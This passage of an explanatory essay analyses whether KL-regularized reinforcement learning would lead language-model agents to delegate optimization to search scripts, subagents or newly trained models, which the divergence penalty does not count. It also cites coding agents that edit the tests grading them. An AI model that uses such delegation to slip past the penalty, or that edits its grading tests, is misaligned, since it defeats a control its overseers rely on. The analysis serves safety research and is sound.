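# Whether KL-regularized reinforcement learning would discover delegation strategies

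## What a divergence penalty allows and what training finds

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called an agent, by trial and reward. The agent attempts a task, a scoring rule gives the attempt a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The agent's policy, written π, is its rule for choosing actions, expressed as probabilities. For a language model, an action is usually one token (a word or piece of a word), and the policy is the model's probabilities for the next token. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, sampled from the policy during training. In a coding task, a rollout might contain some reasoning, a few terminal commands and their output, and a final patch, with a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail.

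Scoring rules rarely capture everything their designers want. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, recalls an agent in a boat-racing game that maximized its score by circling to hit the same boost repeatedly and never finished the race. One common precaution is to keep the trained policy close to a trusted reference policy, π_ref, which is often the model as it was before reinforcement learning. KL-regularized reinforcement learning does this by penalizing the trained policy's Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from π_ref.

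The KL penalty applies only to the agent's own actions. If the agent writes a program to search for high-scoring answers, or starts a second AI system to do so, the penalty does not cover the steps that the program or the second system takes. In theory, then, the agent could do best by creating another optimizer and delegating the work to it. It is much less clear that training would find this strategy, because the agent may almost never try it by chance and the reward for trying it may be rare and delayed.

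### The penalized objective and its best policy

Training of this kind tries to maximize

J(π) = E[r(τ)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

where τ is a rollout, r(τ) its reward, and E the average over rollouts drawn from π. The divergence is the average, over those same rollouts, of log(π(τ)/π_ref(τ)): how much more probable the new policy makes its own behavior than the reference policy did. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. An event of probability e^-10, about 1 in 22,000, carries 10 nats of surprise. The number β is a price, in units of reward per nat.

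The best policy under this objective has a closed form:

π*(τ) = π_ref(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β) / Z

with Z a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, substitute π* back into the objective, which turns into J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π, and a divergence is never negative, so J peaks exactly where π equals π*. (The formula holds for whole rollouts when the environment's replies are predictable. If the replies are random, the same form holds at each step, with expected future reward net of future penalties in place of r.)

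The regularized optimum reweights the reference policy. It never uses a strategy to which π_ref gives zero probability, but it can make a very rare one common, and a modest change in β can determine whether it does. Suppose that ordinary attempts at a task earn 0.5 on average with little spread, that handing the task to a search program earns 1, and that the reference policy uses the search program once in 22,000 attempts. At β = 0.1, the reward advantage adds 5 nats to the log-odds of using the search program, which start at about −10, so the optimal policy uses it in well under 1 percent of attempts. At β = 0.05, the advantage adds 10 nats and the optimal policy uses the program about half the time. At β = 0.02, it uses the program almost every time.

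Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso studied how well such a penalty guards against a faulty reward in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward is a model fitted to data and so always contains some error. If large errors are very rare (light tails), loosening the penalty lets the optimal policy gain as much real usefulness as one likes. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies reach arbitrarily high reward but are no more useful than the base model. This can happen because moving a small probability ε onto outcomes of reference probability q adds roughly ε · log(ε/q) nats of divergence and ε times their reward. If reward climbs faster than log(1/q) as outcomes get rarer, the agent can therefore gain unlimited reward with vanishing divergence. A reward capped at 1, as in pass-or-fail tests, prevents this, but it still allows the trade in the search-program example.

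Quantilization, which Carey credits to a 2016 paper by Jessica Taylor, is a stricter way of staying near a reference. A quantilizer ranks the possible actions by score, keeps the top fraction q of the reference distribution, and samples from those actions in their original proportions. At q = 1 it imitates the reference, and as q shrinks toward zero it approaches the highest-scoring action the reference ever takes. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was, so if the reference behavior has an expected hidden harm of k, the quantilizer's is at most k/q, provided that hidden effects are never beneficial. Carey tested the method on three small control and arcade tasks with deliberately misleading rewards. Quantilizers beat the pure reward-maximizers on all three, but they clearly beat plain imitation only on a simulated hopping robot, and only at q = 0.01. The Alignment Forum,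 a discussion site for AI safety research, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

For delegation, the two schemes differ greatly. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can raise the probability of that 1-in-22,000 strategy to at most about 1 in 220, however high its reward. A KL penalty sets no such limit on any single strategy, so a high enough reward can outweigh the penalty for making the strategy more likely.

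### Why the bill leaves out other processes

The probability of a rollout is the product of the policy's probability for each action, given everything so far, and the environment's probability for each reply. The environment's probabilities are the same under π and π_ref, so they cancel in the ratio π(τ)/π_ref(τ). The log of that ratio is therefore the sum of log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) over the agent's own actions.

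For the divergence penalty, a program that the agent starts is part of the environment. Even if the program examines a million candidates, its output is an environment reply whose factor cancels. The agent is penalized for the tokens that wrote and launched the program. The penalty for reporting the result is very small, because the reference policy, shown the same terminal output, would most likely have reported the same answer.

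Suppose a task needs 2,000 decisions, and making each one well means departing from the reference policy by 0.05 nats. Doing the work directly then produces a divergence of 100 nats. At β = 0.05, the penalty is 5 units of reward, which exceeds the task's maximum reward of 1. If the policy instead launches a process that makes the 2,000 decisions, the divergence is at most the surprisal of the launch. If the reference policy launches such a process once in 22,000 attempts, a policy that always does so has a divergence of 10 nats and a penalty of 0.5. These figures are invented, but in general the penalty for doing the work directly grows with the length of the task, while the penalty for launching a process does not.

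If the second process is another copy of the same model, designers can apply the divergence penalty to its tokens too. This is harder if the process is an arbitrary program, because there is no reference policy to compare it with.

### Where the worry comes from

The idea is older than the use of KL penalties on language models, and it came from attempts to describe an agent that does not try too hard. GreaterWrong's *Mild optimization*, first published on the reference site Arbital, takes the case of a machine told to paint one car pink. The designer wants it to paint the car and stop. Giving it a goal that one pink car fully satisfies does not ensure that it stops, because a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success still ranks above a plan with 0.999, and there is always another precaution to take. A satisficer follows a more careful rule and accepts any plan whose expected score meets a threshold,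 say 0.95. But a fanatically thorough plan also meets the threshold, as does a plan to build a maximizer or become one. Stuart Armstrong had made the point in a 2011 post, *Satisficers want to become maximisers*.

This argument shows only that building a maximizer is permitted. A satisficer has no preference among plans that meet its threshold, so how often it builds a maximizer depends on how it chooses among them. The article holds that a quantilizer is less prone to the problem. The 1/q ceiling suggests why, since it limits how much more likely a rare plan, such as constructing a stronger optimizer, can become. A KL-regularized agent differs from both because it prefers the higher-scoring of two good plans and is penalized at a fixed rate for choosing rare ones.

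The article also said that this kind of behavior was hard to exhibit in the machine learning of its time, or even to represent faithfully in a toy problem, so it recommended theoretical work on idealized agents with unlimited computation. It was written in the 2010s, before language models could write and run their own programs. An agent with a terminal can now start an optimizer in a line or two of code, so it has become easy to build an environment in which delegation is possible, though not necessarily to get training to produce the behavior unprompted.

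*Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*, a post by Alex Appel (Diffractor), addresses a problem with every design that relies on randomness, including quantilizers. Under an ordinary utility function, a mixture of options is optimal only if each option in it is optimal, so an agent that can rewrite itself has a reason to remove the randomness. Appel proposes an agent that plans for the worst case over a whole set of utility functions. Let U be the score the agent can see, V the true score, and ν the reference distribution. If the agent knows only that the average gap between U and V under ν is small, ∫|U − V| dν ≤ ε, then quantilizing is its best response, since the error could be concentrated on any single high-scoring action. Appel proves that an agent of this type, if it revises its set of functions in a particular way as it learns, never expects to gain by turning itself into an optimizer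 for something else.

A commenter under the post replied that the argument depends mostly on the assumed bound. If the bound holds, any policy that builds a harmful optimizer must already be rare under ν, since otherwise the average gap would not be small. But the bound is hard to obtain because simple priors over policies do not cleanly separate those that create optimizers from those that do not. The commenter therefore thinks there is always a region at the top of the ranking where "create an optimizer" makes up most of the mass.

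This can be true even of a rare strategy. Suppose 1 in 1,000 attempts delegates, and half of those reach the top score, compared with 1 in 10,000 of the other attempts. Delegation then makes up 0.1% of all attempts but about five sixths of the top-scoring ones. A quantilizer strict enough to keep only the top scores would delegate most of the time, and its 1/q guarantee would still hold.

The commenter offered no proof and was speaking of simple priors, whereas a language model's distribution comes from text that people wrote. Another reader in the same thread proposed taking ν to be human behavior in some setting. That reader noticed that ν would then lack an action like "stop being a quantilizer", since people are not quantilizers, but could well include "create a successor agent". Likewise, people write search scripts, call solvers and train models, and they publish the code, so the reference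 policy π_ref almost certainly gives delegation some probability. One would have to measure how much on a given task.

Both discussions arrive at the same remedy in principle, which is to count the optimization that the agent sets in motion as the agent's own. Judging whole histories of the world, and not just the agent's actions, would do this. But the commenter pointed out that an agent that has to avoid unfamiliar histories gains a reason to stop humans from doing unfamiliar things. A penalty on the agent's tokens creates no such incentive, but it doesn't count the optimization that the agent delegates. Researchers have kept looking for designs that avoid this gap. Jeremy Gillen's *Detect Goodhart and shut down* proposes in effect that an agent check whether its plan exploits a difference between the specified goal and the intended one, and Gillen lists stability under self-modification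 as one of the proposal's benefits.

### What counts as delegation

From here on, delegation means handing the pursuit of reward to another optimizing process. The easiest case is running a search program. For example, an agent tuning a simulation writes a loop that tries 10,000 settings and keeps the one with the best score. This takes a few dozen tokens, the result comes back within the same rollout, and programmers do it every day. Launching a subagent, a second AI system with its own instructions and tools, is harder because the agent has to describe the task well enough for the subagent to succeed, wait, and then judge the result. Training a new model is harder still. The agent must collect data, choose a loss function, find computing power, fix whatever breaks and use the finished model, and it may get no reward until all of that is done. Each added step can fail, so an agent that hasn't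 been trained to do this is less likely to earn any reward when it tries.

An agent that sorts a table of names before printing it has delegated nothing. Sorting can be described as optimization, since it finds the arrangement with the fewest items out of order, but every correct routine returns the same list, and the agent's reward does not measure the list's order. Suppose the agent instead writes a script that generates 10,000 candidate answers, scores each with a copy of the grader, sorts them by score and submits the top one. The call to the sorting routine is the same, but this is delegation because the script as a whole chooses among alternatives and does so by a stand-in for the agent's reward.

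The definition of delegation leaves many cases unclear. A compiler set to produce fast code searches among ways of arranging a program. If the agent is rewarded for the program's speed, turning on that setting is technically delegation, though hardly anyone would be alarmed by it. GreaterWrong raises the same difficulty with a thermostat, which pushes one part of the world toward a particular temperature but is nothing like a full subagent. The article expresses concern about any rule that doesn't count such devices.

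Delegation can be treated as a matter of degree, measured by how much selection the other process performs. Choosing the best of N samples from a distribution shifts that distribution by at most log N nats, or about 9.2 nats for 10,000 samples. The divergence penalty would count this shift if the agent made it in its own choices, but not if a script did the choosing. A compiler setting selects narrowly for one goal that the user asked for, while a newly trained model could go on selecting across many tasks, long after the rollout that produced it.

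Delegation is not misconduct in itself. Someone who asks for the best settings of a simulation probably wants the policy to write a loop that searches for them. The concern is that once a policy delegates, a low divergence no longer means that the outcome is close to anything the reference policy would have brought about.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

The claim that a KL-regularized agent "would" delegate may mean that the optimal policy under the KL penalty delegates, that the agent samples delegation often enough during training to discover it, or that training then reinforces delegation until the agent does it regularly.

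The claim about the optimum follows from the formula once the reward, the reference policy and β are fixed. In the simplest case, it depends on whether the extra reward exceeds β times the surprise of the launch, which can be true on one task and false on the next. The claim applies to an actual training run only if training reaches the optimum, and Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that one should not assume it does. They name three sources of error: the model may be unable to represent the best policy (approximation), the data are finite (estimation), and the algorithm may stop short of the best solution the model could represent (optimization). They argue that together these errors guarantee systematic departures from the objective, however well the designer specified it.

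The policy learns only from the rollouts sampled during training. If delegation occurs once in 22,000 attempts and a run samples 2,000 rollouts on tasks where it would increase reward, it very likely never appears, so no update can use its reward to make delegation more probable. The optimal policy for that run may still delegate half the time. In that case, coverage, meaning how much probability the reference policy already gives to the strategies a near-optimal policy would use, matters more than what the optimal policy is.

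Training can fail to reinforce a strategy even after the agent samples it. An agent's first search script may crash, or its first subagent may misread the instructions, and these poor early results then lower the probability of a strategy that would have succeeded with practice. Or the script may work, but the reward arrives so much later that the update spreads the credit over hundreds of unrelated tokens. Training may also settle on delegation where the optimal policy would not, because a crude version worked early and the algorithm stopped exploring before it found something better.

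Evidence for one of these claims is therefore weak evidence for the others. A proof about π* doesn't establish how real training runs will behave. A single rollout in which an agent launches an optimizer shows that the strategy has some probability, but training may still not make it common. Coding agents that learn to edit the tests that grade them are evidence of both sampling and reinforcement, though editing tests takes far fewer steps than training a model. The mathematics of the optimum is settled enough to take as given. The rest of the discussion is about whether training samples delegation and whether it then reinforces it, which both remain uncertain.

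## How rare a strategy can be and still be found by sampling

Policy-gradient methods are the usual way to apply reinforcement learning to language models, and REINFORCE is the simplest of them. It draws a batch of rollouts from the current policy and estimates the gradient of expected reward as the average of r(τ) · ∇log π(τ) over the batch. Each term raises its rollout's probability in proportion to the reward. If no rollout in the batch used a strategy, the average has no term for it.

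A widely used variant, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of G rollouts for the same task and gives each one an advantage equal to its reward minus the group's mean reward, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. If the policy delegates with probability p0, a group contains at least one delegating rollout with probability 1 − (1 − p0)^G. With G = 16, this probability is 15 percent at p0 = 10^-2, 0.16 percent at 10^-4 and about one in 60 million at 10^-9.

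The rewards in the group also have to differ. If all 16 rollouts pass or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update. A delegating rollout that passes therefore gets the largest possible advantage when the other 15 fail, and none when they pass without delegating. Other things equal, the policy should learn to delegate first on tasks it can't do directly.

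Such tasks are common in practice. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls them the dead zone and reports that ordinary GRPO solved only about 35 percent of a hard problem set with 16 attempts at each problem. The practitioner's guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run whose reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps because the task was too hard for the model and every attempt failed. *DRIFT* (2026) puts the comfortable range at success rates between 0.2 and 0.8, where at least 83 percent of groups contain both passes and failures. The KL penalty still acts when the rewards are equal. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained a model on 190 mathematics problems for which 512 earlier attempts had either all succeeded or all failed, and found that the penalty dominated the updates.

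### A model with two options

Suppose the policy makes a single choice. With probability p it delegates, with probability 1 − p it does the task directly, and delegating earns Δ more on average. Expected reward is then a constant plus pΔ. Let ℓ = log(p/(1 − p)) be the log-odds of delegating, and let training adjust ℓ. Since dp/dℓ = p(1 − p), gradient ascent with a learning rate of 1 gives

dℓ/dt = Δ · p(1 − p)

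where t counts updates. The factor p is there because only a fraction p of the rollouts delegate. The same factor appears with any number of options: as Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, show, each option's score changes at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage. (If the two options have separate scores, the log-odds move twice as fast, which changes nothing below except the units of time.)

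While p is small, dp/dt is about Δp². Integrating gives 1/p0 − 1/p = Δt, so p becomes large after roughly 1/(Δp0) updates. The first doubling takes half of that time. A plot of delegation frequency would therefore be nearly flat for most of the run and then rise suddenly.

The natural gradient removes the factor p(1 − p) by dividing the ordinary gradient by the policy's Fisher information, which here is also p(1 − p). The log-odds then grow at the constant rate dℓ/dt = Δ, and escape takes about log(1/p0)/Δ updates. With Δ = 0.5 and p0 = 10^-4, that is 18 updates instead of 20,000. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that for simple policies this update is identical to multiplicative weights, a rule that multiplies each option's weight by an exponential of its advantage.

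This calculation requires true gradients, a condition that *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) also places on its own fast rate. A real run has only estimates. With 1,000 rollouts per update and p0 = 10^-4, about nine updates in ten contain no delegation, and in the tenth the estimate divides a single observation by a tiny probability. If that rollout scores 0.5 above or below average, the log-odds of delegation rise or fall by 5 nats. The natural gradient makes far better use of a delegating rollout, but it still takes about 1/p0 rollouts to get one.

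Practical algorithms fall in between. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares them by the weight each gives a task with success rate p: 1 for plain reinforcement learning, 1/√(p(1 − p)) for GRPO, and 1/p for maximum likelihood, the objective of ordinary supervised training. If delegation is the only way to succeed, p is also the probability of delegating, and raising it from p0 = 10^-4 to a substantial level takes about 10,000 updates with plain reinforcement learning, 200 with GRPO and 9 with maximum likelihood.

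These figures again assume exact averages. The paper's method approximates the 1/p weight by averaging over only the successful rollouts, so with T rollouts per task the weight cannot exceed T. In a group of 16, GRPO's division by the standard deviation amplifies a single success about fourfold, however rare successes are. The weighting still matters a great deal when a few rollouts succeed. In an image-classification test, REINFORCE made no real progress from low initial pass rates, while the paper's method learned from equally sparse successes. None of these methods learns from a task on which every rollout fails.

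### Three runs of a million rollouts

Adding the KL penalty to the two-option model changes the equation to

dℓ/dt = p(1 − p) · [Δ − β(ℓ − ℓ0)]

where ℓ0 is the log-odds of delegating under the reference policy. At the start ℓ equals ℓ0, so the penalty exerts no force at all and the policy begins to move just as it would without one. The pull back grows as delegation becomes more common, and movement stops at ℓ = ℓ0 + Δ/β. This is the regularized optimum.

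The table gives three cases, each with Δ = 0.5 and a run of one million rollouts. The last column shows the largest possible gain in the penalized objective over the reference policy.

| p0 | β | Expected delegating rollouts at p0 | Delegation at the optimum | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-2 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 60% | 0.086 |
| 10^-4 | 0.1 | 100 | 1.5% | 0.0014 |
| 10^-9 | 0.01 | 0.001 | nearly 100% | 0.29 |

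In the first case, the optimal policy delegates often, and training reaches that optimum. Suppose the run has 1,000 updates of 1,000 rollouts each, with a learning rate of 1 on the log-odds. After about 300 updates, the policy delegates in about a third of its rollouts, and that share keeps rising toward 60 percent.

At p0 = 10^-4, the run samples delegation about 100 times, but the policy hardly changes. Over 1,000 plain updates, p rises from 1.00 to about 1.05 in 10,000. A faster algorithm would not change the outcome much, because even the optimal policy delegates in only 1.5 percent of rollouts. Delegating every time would add 0.5 to the reward, but its divergence of 9.2 nats would bring a penalty of 0.92 at β = 0.1. A policy that never delegated would score almost as well on the regularized objective as the optimal one.

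With p0 = 10^-9 and β = 0.01, the optimal policy almost always delegates, and the gain is the largest of the three. But there is only a 0.1 percent chance that any of the million rollouts delegates. The run would need three billion rollouts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing delegation at least once.

The cases differ because the penalty grows with log(1/p0), while the number of rollouts needed to sample the strategy grows with 1/p0. For the optimal policy to delegate half the time, β must be about Δ/log(1/p0), which is 0.11 at p0 = 10^-2 and 0.024 at 10^-9. Lowering β by a factor of 4.5 therefore compensates for a strategy being ten million times rarer, and a designer could easily do that while tuning a run. Sampling the rarer strategy as often would take ten million times as many rollouts, an increase nobody can achieve.

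*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves, under mild assumptions, that GRPO's success rate converges to a value above the reference model's. The result holds for approximate training only if the approximation, statistical and optimization errors stay small. If a crucial strategy never appears in a run, the statistical error is large and the guarantee doesn't apply.

The two-option model is crude. It treats every way of delegating as one option, so Δ averages over competent and botched attempts, and it can be negative at first if the policy botches most of them. The model also assumes that the reward arrives promptly and with little noise. It leaves out the other strategies the policy might be learning at the same time, which can substantially change the probability of delegating.

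### How training can make a better strategy rarer

With three options, a good strategy can become less likely even as expected reward rises. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) gives an example with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, which could stand for delegation, an adequate direct method and a poor direct method. If delegation starts with probability 0.05, the adequate method with 0.01 and the poor one with 0.94, plain policy gradient converges quickly to delegation. If the first two probabilities are swapped, it needs over 7,000 updates to escape a policy that mostly picks a worse option.

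The adequate method gains first because the policy samples it five times as often. Delegation begins with an advantage of about 0.85 over the average rollout, but once the adequate method dominates, the average rises close to 0.9 and delegation's advantage shrinks to 0.1. Delegation's score never falls in this process, but its probability can, because the adequate method's score rises faster. The delay can be much longer in problems with many successive decisions, where *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as exponential or even super-exponential.

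*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang et al., 2026) shows that REINFORCE can make an optimal response exponentially rare before its probability recovers, even with exact gradients and a base model that covers the response well. The paper measures coverage by the expected number of draws needed to see an optimal response, which is one over its probability. In its construction, the base model needs at most 6. A KL penalty toward the base model does not prevent this "coverage collapse". A strong penalty keeps the policy too close to the base model to reach a near-optimal result, and a penalty weak enough to allow that result counteracts the collapse only after it has happened. Drawing a handful of responses from the base model and keeping the best would have found the optimal one.

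Their remedy is to periodically reset the reference policy to the current policy. Each round then has a strong penalty and makes a modest, reliable improvement, and the improvements add up. If training solves every round exactly, the policy after t rounds is proportional to π_ref(τ) · exp(t · r(τ)/β), where π_ref is the original reference. For the middle row of the table, with β held at 0.1, delegation reaches 1.5 percent after the first round, 69 percent after the second and 99.7 percent after the third. The penalty therefore bounds delegation only while the reference stays fixed.

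Resets do not remove the need for many samples. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the base model's coverage measure, but the guarantees that Huang and colleagues prove for practical algorithms require a number of rollouts proportional to the measure itself, so a strategy with probability 10^-9 is still too rare to find.

Mei and Osband change the update instead. They multiply each term of the gradient by a factor that depends on the action's advantage times its surprisal, −log π. This factor removes almost all of the effect of rare failures but preserves the full effect of rare successes. The time to escape from near a bad solution then grows with the logarithm of how many times less likely the best option is than the current favorite. They prove this for exact gradients and policies that store a separate score for each option. They also give a counterexample in which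 the mechanism fails because several situations share parameters, as they do in any neural network. In their image-recognition tests, however, a small network still recovered faster from bad starting points with this update.

### Coverage and the price of searching

*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) answers how much of this difficulty is specific to particular algorithms and how much any algorithm would face. Its answer applies to an idealized learner that can access the language model only by drawing samples from it. The paper counts separately how many samples the learner draws and how many of those it sends to the reward function for grading.

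Their coverage coefficient is the largest factor by which the regularized optimum raises the probability of any response:

C_cov = max over x, y of π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)

where x is the prompt and y the complete response. A small value means that the reference policy already produces the optimal responses at a fair rate. In the two-option model C_cov is the share of delegation at the optimum divided by p0, which comes to 60, 146 and one billion for the three rows of the table. The value of 146 looks low for a strategy that appears once in 10,000 rollouts. It is low because the optimum wants so little of that strategy.

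The main lower bound states that the number of samples must be at least on the order of

min{C_cov, exp(R_max/β)}

where R_max is the largest possible reward. The second term is a ceiling, since the optimum never raises any probability by more than exp(R_max/β). The proof hides a single good response among many. A learner can search through the possible policies until one happens to favor the hidden response, which takes a number of tries exponential in the number of parameters, or it can draw from the reference policy about C_cov times until the response turns up. The only other way out is to have a sizable fraction of all possible responses graded.

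This lower bound comes from a worst case with one prompt and one hidden response that nothing else hints at. No algorithm can avoid the bound on every problem, but delegation on a given task may or may not be such a problem. A model that has learned to write search loops for one kind of task may start writing them for another, and its probability of delegating then rises without any search for delegation. If the instructions list a command for launching subagents, p0 may also be thousands of times higher than if the agent has to come up with the idea. The algorithms that match the bound assume a simplified policy, in effect a network in which training adjusts only the last layer.

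Actual training can also do worse than the bound, which applies to the best possible algorithm. In an example from Huang and colleagues, REINFORCE needs exponentially many updates where a few samples would be enough.

### Exploring on purpose

Ordinary training explores passively, sampling responses that the current policy makes likely without favoring new ones. Active exploration seeks out informative responses. In Foster and colleagues' framework, a standard passive method needs about min{C_cov, exp(R_max/β)} graded responses. XPO, an active method from earlier work, needs a number that does not depend on coverage, but nobody knows how to run it efficiently.

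Foster and colleagues' algorithm, SpannerSampling, runs efficiently when coverage is good. It first draws many pairs of responses from the reference policy and sends a pair for grading only if the two responses differ in a direction that the pairs already graded don't account for. It then repeatedly fits a reward model to the graded responses and uses it to pick promising new ones, ignoring the model's predictions in directions with too little data. The number of responses it must sample still grows with C_cov, as the lower bound requires, but the number it must have graded stays modest however rare the good ones are.

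So active exploration reduces the amount of grading but not the amount of sampling. That helps when people or slow experiments supply the reward. For a coding agent whose tests run in seconds, producing a rollout often takes more compute than grading it, so active exploration would help little with finding a rare delegation strategy.

The paper also proves, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, that no algorithm that explores only by sampling from policies of the simplified form above can in general be efficient in both grading and computation, whatever its training loss. This result does not apply to SpannerSampling, because it filters and reweights samples after drawing them.

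Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, later tried active exploration on full language models by adding a novelty bonus to GRPO. They average the model's internal activations over each response to get a vector, and the bonus is large if the vectors of the other responses in the group do not already span its direction. On a set of competition mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way did as well with 80 attempts per problem as the version trained with GRPO alone did with 256.

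A bonus like this could make delegation more common before it has ever succeeded, which plain GRPO cannot do. When all 16 rollouts in a group fail, their rewards are equal but their bonuses differ, so the group still produces an update. A rollout that launches a search program would probably get a larger bonus, because it looks quite unlike 15 attempts to reason out the answer. But the bonus applies only to rollouts that the policy has already sampled, so it would help a lot with a strategy that has probability 10^-3 and not at all with one at 10^-9.

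### Several likely steps in place of one improbable jump

A strategy can have a probability of 10^-9 because it requires a single choice that the reference policy makes once in a billion times, or because it requires 30 choices in a row, each of which the policy makes half the time (2^-30 is about 10^-9). Foster and colleagues define a second coefficient, C_cond, as the largest factor by which the optimum raises the probability of any one token given the tokens before it. For the 30 choices, C_cond is at most 2 even though C_cov is about a billion.

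They give an algorithm whose computation grows with C_cond instead of C_cov. It returns to partly written responses and explores from there, one decision at a time. The gain depends on strong assumptions, mainly that a simple linear function describes the value of each partial response, so data about one helps estimate the value of others. Without such structure, finding one rewarded path among 2^30 equally likely ones still takes about 2^30 tries, because a learner that has made 15 correct choices gets no signal that they were correct.

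Partial rewards are the most common source of such structure. Suppose a strategy takes three steps, and the reference policy takes each step once in 100 attempts when the previous ones are in place, so the whole sequence has probability 10^-6. If the reward advantage of 0.5 comes only at the end, the escape time in the two-option model is two million updates, and a run of a million rollouts contains one example on average. If each step instead earns a third of the advantage by itself, training needs about 600 updates to make each step common in turn, or about 1,800 in all.

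The penalty affects the two versions nearly equally. The full sequence has 13.8 nats of surprise for a gain of 0.5, and each step has 4.6 nats for a gain of 0.167, so the break-even value of β is 0.036 in both cases. Partial rewards hardly change which strategies the optimal policy includes, but they determine whether training can reach that policy.

It is easy to imagine such a sequence for delegation. An agent might first learn to run a quick check on its answer, which catches some errors. Then it puts the check in a loop over five candidate answers, which helps a little more. Then it has the loop generate new candidates from the best earlier ones, which makes the loop an optimizer. Each stage raises reward on its own and makes the next more likely, because a policy that already writes loops is more likely to write a better one. Training a new model offers fewer such stages, because it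 may not raise reward until the model is finished and in use.

Stepping stones can also come from other tasks. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. The model never sampled a correct path, so its reward stayed at zero under plain reinforcement learning. It also stayed at zero under three methods intended for sparse rewards, which improve credit assignment, reward intermediate progress or encourage at least one success among many attempts. When half of the training tasks were smaller graphs, with five branches of five nodes, the model learned to solve the large ones with plain reinforcement learning. A model trained only on the smaller graphs solved about 65 percent of the large ones.

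Not every easier task helped. When the training mixture included graphs with only two branches, the model learned to explore two branches and then commit to an answer. When the easier graphs had five branches of two nodes each, it learned to look the answer up directly and showed no sign of backtracking. In both cases it mastered the easy half of the tasks and made no progress on the hard half. By analogy, tasks that reward short, fixed scripts might teach an agent to write such scripts without bringing it any closer to real delegation.

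Designers also build stepping stones deliberately. *Max Out GRPO Signal* starts the model partway through a known solution and adjusts how much of it to reveal until the success rate reaches a chosen target. *XRPO* (2025) puts worked examples in the prompt for problems where every attempt otherwise fails. Both techniques raise the probability of strategies that someone has already written down. Designers who do not want an agent to delegate are unlikely to give it the first half of a delegating solution, but they would also make delegation more likely if they helped it with a hard problem by showing it a demonstration that includes a search script.

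An intermediate strategy can also delay the discovery of delegation. In the three-option example, the adequate method earns almost as much reward as delegation, and by becoming dominant it delays delegation by thousands of updates. Whether an intermediate strategy helps or hinders depends on how it changes the probability of the next step. A loop over five candidates is already most of a search program, so learning it makes the policy more likely to sample the full program. Learning to solve the task well by hand raises expected reward just as much, but it reduces the reward that delegation could add and makes the policy try delegation less often.

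## What the KL penalty does to the search in real training runs

A language model's reference policy is a learned imitation of what people write, so it gives some probability to things no person would do. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024; Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, 2025) examines how much reward an agent can gain by doing such things while its divergence from the reference policy stays small. The paper contains a theorem about ideal imitators and an experiment with a real language model.

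### How an imitator leaves high reward within reach

Training an imitator on the actions of trusted people makes the people's divergence from the imitator small, and the penalty keeps the agent's divergence from the imitator small, but together these do not limit the agent's divergence from the people. For example, if the imitator takes some action once in 1,000 times and people never take it, an agent that matches the imitator exactly has infinite divergence from the people.

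The theorem measures how much room this leaves. Its imitator predicts people's next actions by averaging over all computable models of their behavior. A model whose program is L bits long starts with a weight of 2^-L, and its weight then rises or falls with the accuracy of its predictions. Now suppose that some event happens for the first time, such as a situation in which the next action will probably send an email to the White House. For every model in the average there is a second model that makes identical predictions until the event and afterwards searches for a high-reward policy and follows it. The second program is longer by at most

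m = K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ) + d bits

where K is the length of the shortest program that computes something, U is the agent's scoring rule, E is the event, v is the score that the policy must exceed (any value below the best achievable), ξ is the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far, and d is a small constant for the search routine. The two models agreed until the event, so no data can have favored one over the other. At least a fraction 2^-m of the imitator's weight therefore lies on models that now predict near-optimal reward-seeking. An agent that behaves this way from then on has a total divergence of at most m bits, or about 0.7m nats.

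This bound does not depend on how careful the people were or how long the agent acts. More training data helps only by making simple first-time events rarer, and it helps extremely slowly, because the complexity of the simplest such event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Until such an event occurs, the agent can copy the imitator without incurring any KL penalty.

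The reward-seeking policy has a low divergence because a search routine is a short program. The penalty covers only the description of the search, however many good decisions the search produces, much as it covers only the launch when an agent starts a separate process. But a low divergence does not make the policy easy to find. At m = 30 the divergence is about 21 nats, which a weak penalty would allow, but the policy is guaranteed only one part in a billion of the imitator's weight, so training that relies on sampling might never find the policy. The imitator is also an idealization that nobody can compute.

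Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator as the reference. It gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model gives it, and the remaining probability is the chance that it asks a person for help. With high probability, an agent's divergence from this imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the people being imitated. Nobody has a practical approximation yet. Even a perfect one would not rule out delegation, since people write search scripts and train models.

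### A teacher that learned to stay silent

In the experiment, the agent writes a teacher's lines in a conversation, and unmodified Mixtral, an open language model, writes the student's. After each student reply, another model scores how positive it sounds, from 0 to 1, and the agent receives that score as reward. The conversation ends at 256 tokens. Mixtral is also the reference policy, and the agent has a divergence budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

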